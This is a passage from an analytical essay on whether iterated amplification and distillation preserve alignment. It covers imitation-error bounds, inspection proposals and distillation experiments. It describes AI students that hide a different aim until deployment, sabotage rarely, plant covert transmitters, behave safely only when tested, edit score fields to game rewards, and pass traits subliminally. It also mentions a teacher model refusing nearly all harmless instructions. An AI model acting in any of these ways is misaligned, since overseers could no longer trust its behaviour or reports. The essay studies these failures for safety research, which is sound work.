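Suppose the team of the lawyer and her copies of A[3] passes every test and really does have the property. Engineers then train A[4] to reproduce the team's reviews. Premise (3) is that A[4] will have the property too.

The claim is easiest to accept for a perfect copy. If A[4] gave every possible output with the same probability as the team, on every possible input, it would behave well wherever the team did and have the same faults in the same situations. Yudkowsky agrees in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that an exact imitation of a person would have exactly that person's alignment, but says that a system that learns to maximise the person's approval might not. He would be fairly comfortable giving Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, "the keys to the universe", because he would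 expect to get them back.

### Three ways to be close

No trained model will be a perfect copy, so Yudkowsky asks how fast the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse. He thinks the answer depends on how we measure "worse".

He expects the guarantee to disappear very quickly if the copy's outputs are only numerically similar to the person's and something clever chooses where they differ. Changing one word can reverse a review's meaning, for example from saying that the liability cap covers late deliveries to saying that it doesn't.

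Alternatively, the copy might behave exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber". Yudkowsky thinks people would have a pretty good guarantee if they knew for sure that this was the only difference. A slightly duller lawyer misses more clauses but still works for her client rather than the supplier.

The copy might instead pass the Turing test, so that a person can't tell it from the original. Yudkowsky thinks this offers no protection against harms that a person can't detect, including many lethal ones. Developers want a copy that differs from the original only in being less able, but most of the tests they can run show only that people don't notice a difference.

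### The Rubik's cube program

Yudkowsky's worry about undetectable differences comes from a more general problem he calls "X-and-only-X". Developers can easily check and train for X, but they want a system optimised for X and nothing else, which is much harder to check.

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. They can run the program, confirm that it solves cubes, and score it by the number of moves it needs. But the program might also vary the computer's memory activity in a way that transmits mobile phone signals. This wouldn't lower its score, which depends only on how it solves the cube.

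Christiano described the cause slightly differently. He wrote that training for X optimises only for X, but is liable to produce a system that itself optimises for Y, and whose actions then serve both X and Y.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem. An honest programmer would write a cube solver with no hidden transmitter, and so would an exact copy of her. Yudkowsky called exact imitation a genuinely different viewpoint and said it was why he remained excited about Christiano's work. Without it, a team that wants "only X" has to solve new basic problems, while a less careful team simply trains for X. He guessed that such difficulties would together add about two years to development.

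### What a small imitation error guarantees

For an inexact copy, the protection is only as good as the measure of closeness. An imitation error is a stated measure of how far a student's behaviour differs from its teacher's on a stated set of inputs. One common choice is total variation distance. For an input x, let P(y|x) be the probability that the teacher gives output y, and Q(y|x) the probability that the student does. The distance is half the sum of the differences over all outputs:

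TV(x) = ½ Σ |P(y|x) − Q(y|x)|

Suppose that on one contract the team would advise signing with probability 70%, renegotiating with probability 25% and walking away with probability 5%. The student's probabilities are 68%, 26% and 6%. The differences add up to 4 percentage points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.02.

Total variation distance is also the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set of outputs. Whatever someone counts as a bad output on this contract, the student is at most 0.02 more likely than the team to produce one. Nobody has to list the bad outputs in advance, or even be able to recognise them. Averaging over the training inputs gives

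chance of a bad output from the student ≤ chance from the teacher + average TV.

If the average distance is 0.001, the chance of any bad output rises by at most 0.001 on inputs like those in training. For example, if the team never plants the hidden transmitter, the student plants it in at most one in 1,000 programs.

But the mix of inputs usually changes after training. Suppose merger agreements make up 0.1% of the training questions but 5% of the questions people ask after training, which makes them 50 times more common. If no kind of input becomes more than 50 times more common, the average distance in use is at most 50 × 0.001, or 0.05. This bound can't be improved without more information. A student could copy the team perfectly on everything except mergers and give harmful advice on every merger. Its average distance in training would be 0.001, but it would do harm on 5% of real questions.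 There is no bound for a kind of input that never occurred in training.

There is also no useful bound when people call the assistant many times and one bad output is enough to ruin the project. The simplest bound adds up the chances of a bad output on each call. For 1,000 calls at 0.001 each, the sum is 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. If bad outputs were independent, the chance of at least one could still be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the simple bound at 1%, engineers would need an average distance of 0.00001.

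These calculations also assume that the student's outputs don't affect its later inputs. If A[4] negotiates with a supplier over a hundred emails, one slip can lead to an exchange unlike anything in its training data. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review known results on this problem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). If a student errs at a rate of ε per step in situations that the teacher would have reached, its total error over T steps can be as large as T²ε, because the first slip can come at any step and spoil every step after it. With ε = 0.001 and 100 emails, the bound is ten errors. Where recovery from a slip is possible, a better training method lowers the bound to Tε, or 0.1 errors.

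*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) gives a driving example that shows how a safeguard can prevent recovery from a mistake. A demonstrator stays at a safe distance behind another car, and an imitator does the same except that it accelerates by mistake with a small probability. Its training has taught it to return to the demonstrator's position, and if the probability is 0.001, it spends 99.7% of its time there. The designers then add a rule that forbids unsafe positions. After a mistake, the rule only allows the imitator to move onto the side strip. The training data contain no example of leaving the strip, so the imitator stays there forever.

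Even where these bounds apply, they concern averages. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where developers have to avoid the worst failures. An average distance of 0.001 may be acceptable for reviews of small contracts, but it gives little assurance about the one question where a wrong answer could bankrupt the company.

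### From the training loss to a bound

Engineers don't usually measure total variation distance. They train the student with a log loss, which is −ln Q(y|x) for whichever output y the teacher gave. As *SAFARI* (2020), a paper on robot imitation, explains, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student on the inputs that the teacher meets:

KL(x) = Σ P(y|x) ln [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)]

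Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. With natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat,

TV ≤ √(KL / 2),

and the same inequality holds between their averages.

To guarantee an average distance of 0.001 this way, engineers would need an average divergence of at most 0.000002 nats per review. Divergence adds up over a text, so for a 1,000-word review that is two-billionths of a nat per word. A student that diverges by 0.01 nats per word diverges by 10 nats over the same review. Pinsker's inequality then only guarantees that the distance is at most about 2.2, which is useless because the distance can never exceed 1.

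The engineers also can't read the divergence off the loss. The average loss is the divergence plus the teacher's own unpredictability, since the lawyer could phrase the same advice in many ways. If a loss of 2,010 nats per review includes 2,000 nats from her unpredictability, the divergence is 10 nats. But nobody can calculate her unpredictability that precisely, so the engineers can't tell whether the divergence is 10 or 0.

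I worry more about how little the log loss penalises rare additions. Suppose the team would never sabotage a review, and a student copies it perfectly except that it sabotages one review in 1,000. This adds −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats, to the divergence. If another student sabotages reviews at the same rate and also diverges by 10 nats because its wording is a little off, reducing the wording divergence by 0.1% lowers its loss ten times as much as removing the sabotage would.

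Developers often train a copy further with rewards and penalise it for diverging from the original copy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain the system when the original copy is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, meaning that it weighs several hypotheses about what she would do. To see why this is plausible, suppose the person would never take some harmful action, but the original copy isn't certain of that and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that takes the action every time diverges from the original copy by ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which is less than the student above diverged through wording alone.

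Total variation distance can also be far too strict. A student that always gave the team's advice in noticeably plainer words could be at a distance close to 1 from the team, even if its intentions were perfect. The same would probably be true of Yudkowsky's slightly duller Christiano, because he would rarely write the same sentences as the original. Requiring a small total variation distance would therefore rule out many good copies, but no comparable theorem covers the kind of closeness we want.

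### Whether the learner is already dangerous

More exact copying would make all these errors smaller, but Yudkowsky thinks that attempting it is itself dangerous. Imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

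An AI that could exactly copy a person would therefore have to be extremely capable, and Yudkowsky doesn't see how it could be anything less than a superintelligence. Developers would need it before the scheme had aligned anything, so they would rely on an unaligned superintelligence to produce their first trustworthy assistant. If they used a weaker learner instead, the copies would be less exact and they could quickly lose the guarantee. If they could somehow align the powerful learner first, he doesn't see why they wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly.

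Christiano had once sketched a way to get honest copies from untrusted learners. Developers would train something like a million different predictors of what a person would write, ask the person when the predictors disagreed, and discard those that did badly. Yudkowsky tried to estimate how many questions this would take. Suppose a dishonest predictor reserves one-millionth of its probability for planted messages and is otherwise honest. Each real answer lowers its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by only about one part in a million, so it would take about seven million answers to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. If each answer takes a person a day of thought, that is about 19,000 years of one person's time. The cause is the same as in the sabotage example, where training barely penalizes the student for a rare addition.

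Christiano thought a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor might be enough under plausible assumptions. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons, and he agreed that a millionfold slowdown would rule out the approach.

Cohen and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for a related design. Their imitator keeps several models of the demonstrator that fit the evidence well. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one model assigns 70% to signing and 30% to renegotiating, and another assigns 60% and 40%, the imitator has a 60% chance of signing, a 30% chance of renegotiating and a 10% chance of asking.

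If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, the design caps its probability with the imitator in charge. This holds even if the situations keep changing. The imitator also asks questions less often over time. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with fussy clients, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

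The proof assumes that one of the imitator's initial models describes the demonstrator correctly, and that the demonstrator is always available. In iterated amplification, the demonstrator is the lawyer with her whole team. An inexact copy can therefore come with a guarantee, but this guarantee depends on keeping the slow team available after distillation was supposed to have replaced it.

### Christiano's reply: inspect the student

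Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said he doesn't rely on it. He hopes to train imperfect imitations "that definitely don't do problematic optimization". They will make many mistakes and may not even be competent without further amplification, but he wants them to stay aligned despite being much less able.

One part of his plan is what he calls informed oversight. If an agent has optimised an action for some bad consequence, a smarter overseer should be able to tell that the action has this consequence. To do so, the overseer needs to see some of how the agent thinks. He suggests the agent might share some of its internal weights with a second model that explains the agent's actions. In the cube example, the overseer would use this access to find out why the program writes to memory in such an odd pattern, even though testing its cube-solving would reveal nothing.

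The other part is robustness in the worst cases, which his argument about reinforcement learning also needed. Besides searching for inputs that make the student do harm, developers could try to prove that there are none, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it won't. A version of premise (3) that reflects both parts would be:

3*. If Amplify(H, A[n]) has the property and can detect any harmful optimisation in A[n+1], including on inputs that are rare or absent in training, then any A[n+1] that passes its inspection has the property.

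For this version I take the property to be benignity, since a student can pass such an inspection without having learned to want what the lawyer wants. The team now has to inspect the student as well as supply its examples. This makes the premise more believable, but it requires an ability that nobody has yet demonstrated. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if either part proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

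He also listed both as possible dealbreakers in *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 post in which he offered $10,000 for the best evidence against his approach. One of the winners, Eric Langlois, asked in the comments why, if distillation can preserve a property such as corrigibility, we shouldn't distil it from a person straight into a powerful agent and skip all the rounds. The reply in the thread was that distillation is supposed to start from a more powerful agent that is already aligned. If it worked without one, amplification would be unnecessary. Premise (3*) also assumes such an agent, because an inspector much weaker than the student probably couldn't understand it.

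Researchers disagree about how likely such inspection is to work. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano is optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, is pessimistic.

In a more recent account, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a plan to estimate catastrophic risk from a model's weights, and then train the model until its estimated risk is acceptably low. Much remains to be done. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than testing it on random inputs. But the algorithm's accuracy is an average over random weights, which a trained model doesn't have, and the inputs are Gaussian noise instead of real questions. The researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand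 a single non-trivial example of the learned structure it needs to identify.

The researcher also explains why inspecting a finished model might never be enough. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be scrambled like this, an overseer would learn nothing more by looking inside. ARC therefore plans to watch structures form during training. For the lawyer's team, this would mean inspecting A[4] throughout its training.

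### A matching student with a different aim

Inspection matters because measuring imitation errors can't reveal the aim of a student that makes none. Suppose A[4]'s aim is to remain in use. During training, the best way to achieve this is to write exactly the reviews the team would write, so its distance from the team is zero and gradient descent has nothing to correct. Later, it receives contracts that it can recognise as real work that nobody will compare with the team's reviews. If such inputs never occurred in training, the earlier bounds don't apply to them, and A[4] may behave quite differently.

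Whether training would produce such an aim is a separate question. Many aims are consistent with the same reviews, so if a model acquires one, which one it acquires depends on what is easiest for the training process to find.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides this problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether we would like a model that really tried to achieve the training objective. Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that really does try to achieve it. In his analysis, imitating an amplified overseer addresses outer alignment. With unlimited data and an unlimited model, the process would approach an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so the objective is good if that tree is aligned. For inner alignment, he relies on something other than the choice of teacher, because a good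 teacher doesn't determine what objective the student learns.

One addition Hubinger considers is having the amplified overseer inspect the model every time its training target changes. The inspections have to be frequent because a model that has become deceptive may start to hide the evidence. The overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the model has learned to imitate, but Hubinger points out that the model might become stronger than those systems if it finds a much more compact way to do their work. He thinks some compression of this kind is necessary to make the method competitive. This weakens the assumption that the overseer is always stronger than the model. Even if the overseer is stronger, hiding a deception might be easier than finding it.

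He suggests that overseers might do better to check for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the tree of people would say, without considering the consequences. A model that does consider them might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person who consults it easier to predict and therefore to imitate.

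He also considers relaxed adversarial training, which trains the model on both imitation and the overseer's estimate of its chance of catastrophe. This might prevent deception from developing in the first place. But training against the overseer's judgment also rewards unsafe behaviour that she fails to recognise. If she can recognise only half of the ways a model might go wrong, the surviving failures will tend to come from the other half.

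*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. It answers six arguments to the contrary, including two from Yudkowsky, one from Christiano, and one from Hubinger and colleagues about deceptive models. One obvious reason for optimism is that the people in the training data don't take over the world, so a model that tried to would be a bad copy. I find this fairly persuasive for situations like those in the data, but less so for a system that could overpower everyone around it. No one has ever been in that position, so the data can't show how a good person would behave there.

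### Extreme situations

A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* made this the central objection. The commenter argued that alignment depends strongly on what a system does in extreme situations, because the existence of a very capable AI is already one. Developers can't easily test a system in such situations, so even the first round might fail to preserve alignment.

The commenter asked what would happen if "the tails come apart immediately", meaning that two things that usually go together diverge at the extremes. Tall people tend to weigh more, for example, but the tallest person in a country is rarely the heaviest. Similarly, A[1] might agree with the lawyer about ten thousand supply contracts, then disagree with her completely when it has the chance to take control of the company's accounts. Its agreement about contracts doesn't limit how much it could disagree about the accounts,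 because training never included that choice.

Christiano accepted part of this. He expected a model in unusual situations to fall back on habits that had been useful in training, so he didn't expect it to match its teacher's judgment there. He mainly wanted it to remain corrigible, or something like it. That requires corrigibility to be a coherent idea that is easy enough to learn, which he thought was probably true but far from certain. It also requires methods for avoiding catastrophic failures to work outside the training distribution. He suspected they could, but was even less confident about this.

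The reply makes the task easier, because A[1] would only need to leave the decision to the lawyer, without knowing what she would do with sudden control of the company. But the bounds on imitation error don't guarantee that it would defer to her, since the training data may never have shown deference in that situation either. Christiano has to rely on corrigibility generalising better than other behaviour, or on inspection finding the cases where it doesn't.

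Another participant thought researchers could already test a version of the objection by changing AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. In both systems, a calculation applies the rules to the whole board to decide who has won, without advice from the network. The participant suggested letting the network influence this calculation, for instance by choosing which parts of the board it can see, and observing whether training becomes unstable. If it did, researchers would learn something about the risks of a judge who depends on the student's advice. If training remained stable, they would still need to test the trained network in positions unlike those it had practised on, because the objection is about what happens in such positions.

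## What trained students lose and inherit in experiments

A student too small to reproduce everything its teacher does can also lose behaviour that does appear in its training data. A student can also acquire traits of its teacher that nobody can find in the data. Researchers have produced both effects in language models.

### Why a small student drops rare behaviour first

Suppose that for one type of contract, the lawyer's team writes an ordinary review 90% of the time, asks the client a question first 9% of the time, and warns that something is badly wrong 1% of the time. A[4] is too small to learn all three, so it has to give one up almost entirely. If it asks questions a hundred times too rarely, the KL divergence from teacher to student rises by 0.33 nats. If it gives warnings a hundred times too rarely, the divergence rises by only 0.04. Training therefore gives up the warnings, although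 the client would probably miss them most.

This divergence, the forward KL, weights each output by how often the teacher gives it. It grows without limit as the student's probability of giving one of the teacher's outputs approaches zero, so training pushes the student to give all of them at least some probability. Some engineers instead minimise the reverse KL, which weights each output by how often the student gives it. If the teacher gives a warning 1% of the time, a student that never does so has a reverse KL of only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats.

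A student trained to cover all of the team's recommendations can produce compromises that the team would reject. Suppose the team recommends liability caps of around $3 million for nine-tenths of contracts and around $9 million for the dangerous tenth, with a standard deviation of $1 million in each group. A very limited student can't tell the groups apart, and its recommendations must follow a single bell curve. The forward KL is lowest when that curve has a mean of $3.6 million and a standard deviation of about $2.1 million. About 20% of the student's recommendations then fall between $5 million and $7 million, compared with 2% of the team's. Under the reverse KL, the best curve is centred near $3 million, so the student gives the normal advice but almost never recommends the higher cap.

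The reverse KL has the advantage of heavily penalising outputs that the team would never give, such as the one-in-1,000 sabotage that barely changes the log loss. This only works if the sabotage turns up when engineers sample the student's outputs. The engineers also need to know how likely the team would be to give each sampled output, and they can get that probability from a model but not from a human, such as a lawyer.

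### Aligning before distilling

Developers often distil a large model first and align the small one afterwards, because small models are cheaper to train. Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that alignment should come first. They use "alignment" to mean training on rewards or preferences, which is narrower than the invariant.

They give two reasons why such training can't easily restore what distillation removed. Rewards reinforce only what a model does, and a student that has nearly lost a behaviour rarely does it. The usual methods also penalise a model for departing from its starting point. If A[4] starts with a one-in-a-million probability of giving a warning, and training raises this to one-half, each warning incurs a penalty of ln(500,000), or about 13, times the penalty's strength. If A[4] had started at 1%, the multiplier would be about 4.

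Cha and Cho first tested the argument on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, and they rewarded models for producing points from one chosen cluster. Their larger model could represent six clusters, while the model they distilled from it could represent four, or three in a harder version. They also sharpened the larger model's output before copying it, which shifts probability from rare outputs to common ones.

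In the example shown, the distilled model's points were just as plausible as the larger model's. But the probability it gave to real points fell by a typical factor of about 2.6, because it had lost whole clusters. Engineers could miss the same kind of loss in A[4] if they read a sample of its reviews and found nothing wrong with any of them.

Over 20 runs per setting, aligning the larger model before distilling it generally gave higher rewards and more consistent results than distilling first. This held for three alignment algorithms, and training the models that were distilled first for longer didn't make up the difference.

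In the language-model test, Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model on text from a 1.7-billion-parameter one, then distilled it into a 135-million-parameter one. Aligning before the final distillation again gave higher rewards. This is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because the reward favoured sentences to which another sharpened model assigned high probability, and those are mostly common sentences. The better pipeline also aligned a larger model, so size may explain some of the difference.

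Iterated amplification already uses the recommended order, since the team should have the property before anyone copies it. The results are evidence against repairing A[4] after a poor distillation, a fallback that developers might otherwise rely on. The recommended order doesn't protect everything, however. With one of the algorithms, the language model that Cha and Cho aligned first ended up covering slightly less than the other, which they attribute to the final distillation. If the team rarely gives warnings, it would help for engineers to include extra contracts that call for a warning.

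### Refusals before and after distillation

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already had safety training and distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using harmless training questions. They then measured how often the students complied with harmful requests.

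The experiments also varied the format of the training text. The chat format includes the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, and the plain format leaves them out. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, on the test where each student deteriorated most.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
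| LLaMA, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% |

Other tests showed much smaller changes. On AdvBench, no distilled student complied with more than 6% of requests.

The teachers may not be the cause, since training on harmless questions evidently weakens refusals by itself. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma and Qwen in the chat format on the same questions and reference answers without a teacher, the models did about as badly (53% and 32%). Only LLaMA did clearly worse with a teacher (40%) than without one (23%).

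In the two model families where Budathoki and colleagues gave teacher and student different formats, the damage almost disappeared, whichever had the chat format. With these mixed formats, Gemma complied with 17% or 18% of requests on SORRY-Bench. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most, but these results fit equally well with the idea that a teacher changes a student most when both receive the question in the same format.

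Comparing each student with its earlier self shows that a student can lose a good disposition when its training data give it no occasion to use it. A[4], for example, could lose its habit of refusing to help with fraud just because nobody asks the lawyer's team for such help. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the teacher's caution the student copied.

Two other studies compare students with teachers and report opposite results. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students of OpenAI's o1-mini that had notable safety failures. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) succeeded against o1-mini itself 3.1% of the time. The paper hypothesizes that distillation amplified the teacher's small flaws, that harmless training data weakened the students' earlier safety training, and that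 the teacher's refusals came from complex internal reasoning, which students may not learn from the refusals alone.

*SafeSteer* (2026) reports students that improved on their teacher. The teacher was a model altered so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned its safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. This result doesn't support premise (3), because the students improved on the teacher by failing to copy part of its behaviour.

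Refusal rates also don't measure whether a student stays honest. A student can decline every harmful request and still present guesses as facts, and distillation could encourage this. For example, a teacher might state that a contract has no cap on liability after reading the contract, and a smaller student might learn to make such statements just as confidently without being able to find the relevant clause reliably. Engineers can check for this by asking the teacher and student the same questions and comparing how confident each says it is with how often it is right.

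### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reference to owls from its output and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on what remained. The copy also developed a preference for owls. The effect also occurs when the first model writes computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and Cloud and colleagues used the maths solutions to pass on misaligned behaviour.

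In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each student on 10,000 lists of three-digit numbers, then asked it each of 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student of the wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers when the researchers kept the model's standard instructions.

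Students don't inherit every trait from their teachers. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to tasks such as listing colours, names and minerals, and found some transfer in all of them. When the teacher summarised news stories, the student inherited a love of whales almost completely but didn't inherit a love of giraffes at all.

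For the lawyer's team, this means deleting bad examples may not be enough. Suppose A[3] slightly favours suppliers, and engineers discard every review in which they can detect the slant, then train A[4] on the rest, all of which an expert would approve. If A[4] starts from the same base model as A[3], it may still favour suppliers.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. The version below illustrates the idea for a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

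Let teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ₀. The teacher then takes a small training step that gives it a trait, moving its parameters to θ₀ + εv, where v is the direction of the step and ε is small. Now choose any input. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on that input changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about εJv. One small training step of size η toward the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by ηεJᵀJv. The product of this change with the teacher's direction v is

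ηε · vᵀJᵀJv = ηε |Jv|² ≥ 0.

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves in the teacher's direction unless training left the teacher's output on that input unchanged, in which case the student doesn't move. To a first approximation, the student's step can't make it worse at what the teacher was trained to do, and normally makes it better.

The theorem assumes a shared starting model, small changes and a single training step. It places no condition on the inputs, so they can be number lists or contract reviews. If the student starts from a different model, the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs is no longer εJv, so the squared term doesn't appear and the student's step could point in any direction relative to the trait.

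Real training takes many steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the later ones promote the trait. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined this with a small network that reads handwritten digits and has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. They trained a teacher on the digits using only the ten outputs. Then they trained a student with the same starting parameters to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

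The student never saw a digit or a label, but it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. At 78% of training steps, the update that matched the spare outputs also pointed slightly toward better digit reading. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but over about 300 steps this overlap was enough to teach the student to read digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

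This removal works only if engineers already know what the trait is and can measure it. A milder defence, which holds the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

### Steering vectors and the limits of the effect

The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the owl-loving teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains that case through steering vectors. A model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour.

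Blank and colleagues found that telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a single vector to its activations. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, students trained on its number lists acquired almost no love of cats. When they added the vector without the instruction, the students did acquire it. The students' activations had shifted in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the acquired preference.

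On this account, a vector has effects that people can read, such as talk of cats, and effects specific to one model, such as slightly different choices of numbers. Filtering removes only the readable effects. The student learns the vector from the effects that remain, so it shows the readable effects too.

The account also explains why the effect mostly fails between different base models. A vector from one model usually doesn't help it predict another model's number lists, and OLMo, an open model, predicted Qwen's lists less well with its vectors than without them. But vectors did help across two versions of OLMo, so developers shouldn't assume that any difference between teacher and student will block the transfer. Blank and colleagues could also partly predict which traits would pass to students. For four animals, the vectors had no effect on the model's stated preferences, and students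 didn't pick up a preference for those animals either.

In Qwen, adding the vector to the original model didn't fully reproduce the preference that fine-tuning had caused. The effect may also depend on the training method, which matters more to developers. Both research groups mostly used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training small additions to them. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights of three language models, the preference didn't transfer. Nief and colleagues found the same, and even with LoRA the effect faded when the additions were too simple or too complex.

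The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the standard instructions, which call the model Qwen. The rate fell to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed those instructions, and to 19.9% when they changed the name to ChatGPT. They conclude that the effect is fragile.

That is somewhat reassuring, but the problem remains. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method. The digit network learned from its teacher without LoRA. A trait that appears only in a familiar context could also be dangerous if the lawyer works in that context every day and the testers don't.

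### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Removing a steering vector requires engineers to know which trait they are looking for. Egan and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that avoids this requirement. They use one teacher to produce datasets for many unrelated tasks, fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset, and compare how the weights changed. The teacher's disposition should cause a small change of about the same size every time, whereas the skills should cause large changes that vary from task to task.

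Suppose four of these updates contain 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 units of a trait, and 9, 1, 9 and 1 units of a skill. Their average contains five times as much of the skill as of the trait. The method in effect divides the average amount of each by its variance across the tasks, which gives 1 / 0.01 = 100 for the trait and 5 / 16, or about 0.3, for the skill. The resulting direction is almost entirely the trait.

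Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks by computing the direction from nine of them and removing it from the model they had trained on the tenth. For every animal and task they show, some amount of removal eliminated the preference without harming the model's performance on the task. When they exaggerated the direction, the model began to mention the animal in answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?", so an auditor could discover the trait without guessing it first.

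The researchers tested only one model and only animal preferences, and they note that the method might miss a trait that appears under special conditions. The method also returns a direction even when the teacher has no harmful trait. If the lawyer's team is consistently honest, honesty might be the most consistent trait it passes on. Engineers who removed the direction without first checking what it did could remove the property they wanted to preserve.

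### Exploits that pass from teacher to student

The method also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. That is reasonable for a love of owls but not for cheating, since a teacher may cheat more on tasks where cheating helps. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) shows that students can learn this sort of behaviour too.

The study used four training environments, each with a loophole. Models could gain reward by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, by overstating how likely their answers were to be right, by copying text to raise an automatic score, or by changing a score field they could access. The models often discovered the loopholes without being told to exploit them. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, and in those cases a developer who watched only performance would have seen no problem. Other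 models then learned the exploits when they were fine-tuned on a capable teacher's outputs.

An exploit can be visible in the data to someone who knows what to look for, whereas a love of owls isn't visible in a list of numbers. A student can copy a visible exploit, so changing the base model wouldn't necessarily stop it from being passed on. Several exploits persisted less strongly in students that copied them than in models that discovered them through rewards. Retraining might therefore work better on A[4] than on the assistant it copied, though engineers would have to notice the exploit first.

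### When hidden inheritance helps

The one-step theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones. If the team's assistants are honest, their ordinary contract reviews could push a student from the same base model toward honesty, even if honesty is never at issue in those reviews. This supports premise (3) in a way that bounds on imitation error can't, because an inherited disposition might also shape the student's behavior in situations that the training data omit.

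How much support it gives depends on whether the disposition appears in such situations. The wolf experiment is discouraging because changing the name in the instructions removed most of the preference. A trained habit of honesty might be sturdier than a preference from one line of instructions, but these experiments don't show that.

The lawyer also has no parameters to share with a student, so her good intentions can reach A[4] only through what she visibly does. The hidden channel carries the dispositions of the models on her team, including the one that engineers train to predict her answers, which produces much of the data. If that model has a slant of its own, the student could inherit it even if the model imitates her reviews well.

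Developers can partly control what a student inherits by choosing its base model. If they have good evidence that the team's models are sound, starting A[4] from the same base gives it another way to pick up their good dispositions. If they suspect a hidden fault, a student from an unrelated base is safer, but the data must explicitly demonstrate every good habit it should learn, including the rare warnings that a small student is most likely to drop.

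## Repeating the rounds: whether small losses accumulate

Most of the experiments on distilled students covered a single round, but iterated amplification might need dozens. Premise (4) is that the losses from amplification and distillation stay small over all the rounds. This depends partly on how much each round loses, but more on whether later rounds repair the loss or enlarge it.

### Two ways to add up the losses

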